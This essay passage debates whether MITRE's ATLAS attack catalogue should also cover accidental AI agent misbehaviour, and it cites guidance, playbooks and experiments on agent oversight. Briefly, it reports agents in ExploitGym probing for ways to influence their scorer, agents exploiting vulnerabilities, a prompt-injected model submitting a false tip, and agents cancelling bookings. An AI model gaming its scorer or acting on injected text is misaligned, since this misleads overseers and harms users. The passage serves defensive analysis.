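On one view, an attack catalogue should cover only attackers and leave error to safety analysis, which studies how systems fail when nobody intends harm. The definition of a control incident fits this view because it separates an agent's own actions from those an adversary caused. So does METR's proposal, reported by The Decoder, that AI companies investigate the "motives" behind serious misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Neither document states a position on ATLAS, but a catalogue of attack techniques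 would be poorly suited to the investigations METR proposes.

Incidents without an attacker can also need a different response. RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026) argues that existing plans assume a human adversary, whereas containing a misbehaving model means correcting its behaviour. Changing stolen passwords would shut out an intruder, but an agent that misunderstood its task could repeat the same action with the new ones.

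Keeping ATLAS narrow also keeps its "realized" grade informative. If MITRE counted accidents, the grade would no longer distinguish a method that criminals use from something that once went wrong in a test.

The other position is that one threat model should cover both kinds of harm, because the same tools and permissions make them possible. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, puts data poisoning and user error in the same scheme, under the heading "AI Incident". In May, six agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published guidance on the subject. TinyFish quotes it as advising organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly". CISA's recommendations include threat modelling, limits on agents' access and stronger oversight.

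Capable agents can look for security gaps without an outside attacker. This weakens a reason security analysts often give for treating attackers separately from accidents, which is that only attackers look for gaps. The agents in ExploitGym spent days looking for ways to influence the scorer, and under the October guidance, developers should expect agents to frequently find and exploit vulnerabilities and configuration errors. A sandbox that would contain a faulty program may not contain an agent trying to complete its task by any available route.

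Many of the protections in ATLAS also work when there is no attacker. Least privilege, which is part of the first of the ten practices in the October guidance, limits the damage from both hijacked and mistaken agents. Human approval could have stopped the false tip if someone had read the form before the model submitted it. One rule meant for prompt injection requires confirmation once outside text has entered the context. It would have applied here too, because the model had just read a stranger's web page. That rule would not have helped with MATRA's cancelled bookings, where the only instruction came from the owner.

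The stronger case is for including accidents in the threat model but limiting MITRE's ATLAS catalogue to attacks by adversaries. An owner whose customer records have leaked has the same problem whether a criminal or a misunderstanding caused the leak. An analyst can list an accident as a threat without giving it an ATLAS label, so MITRE doesn't need to add accidents to the catalogue.

Studying attacks and mistakes separately can also lead to conflicting advice. In the sepsis experiment, a team became safer when one agent, the safety lead, had permission to change every part of the system. An analyst who considered only attacks would probably recommend removing that permission, because it would make the safety lead the most valuable agent to hijack. An analyst who considered only mistakes might never ask what a stranger's message could make the safety lead do.
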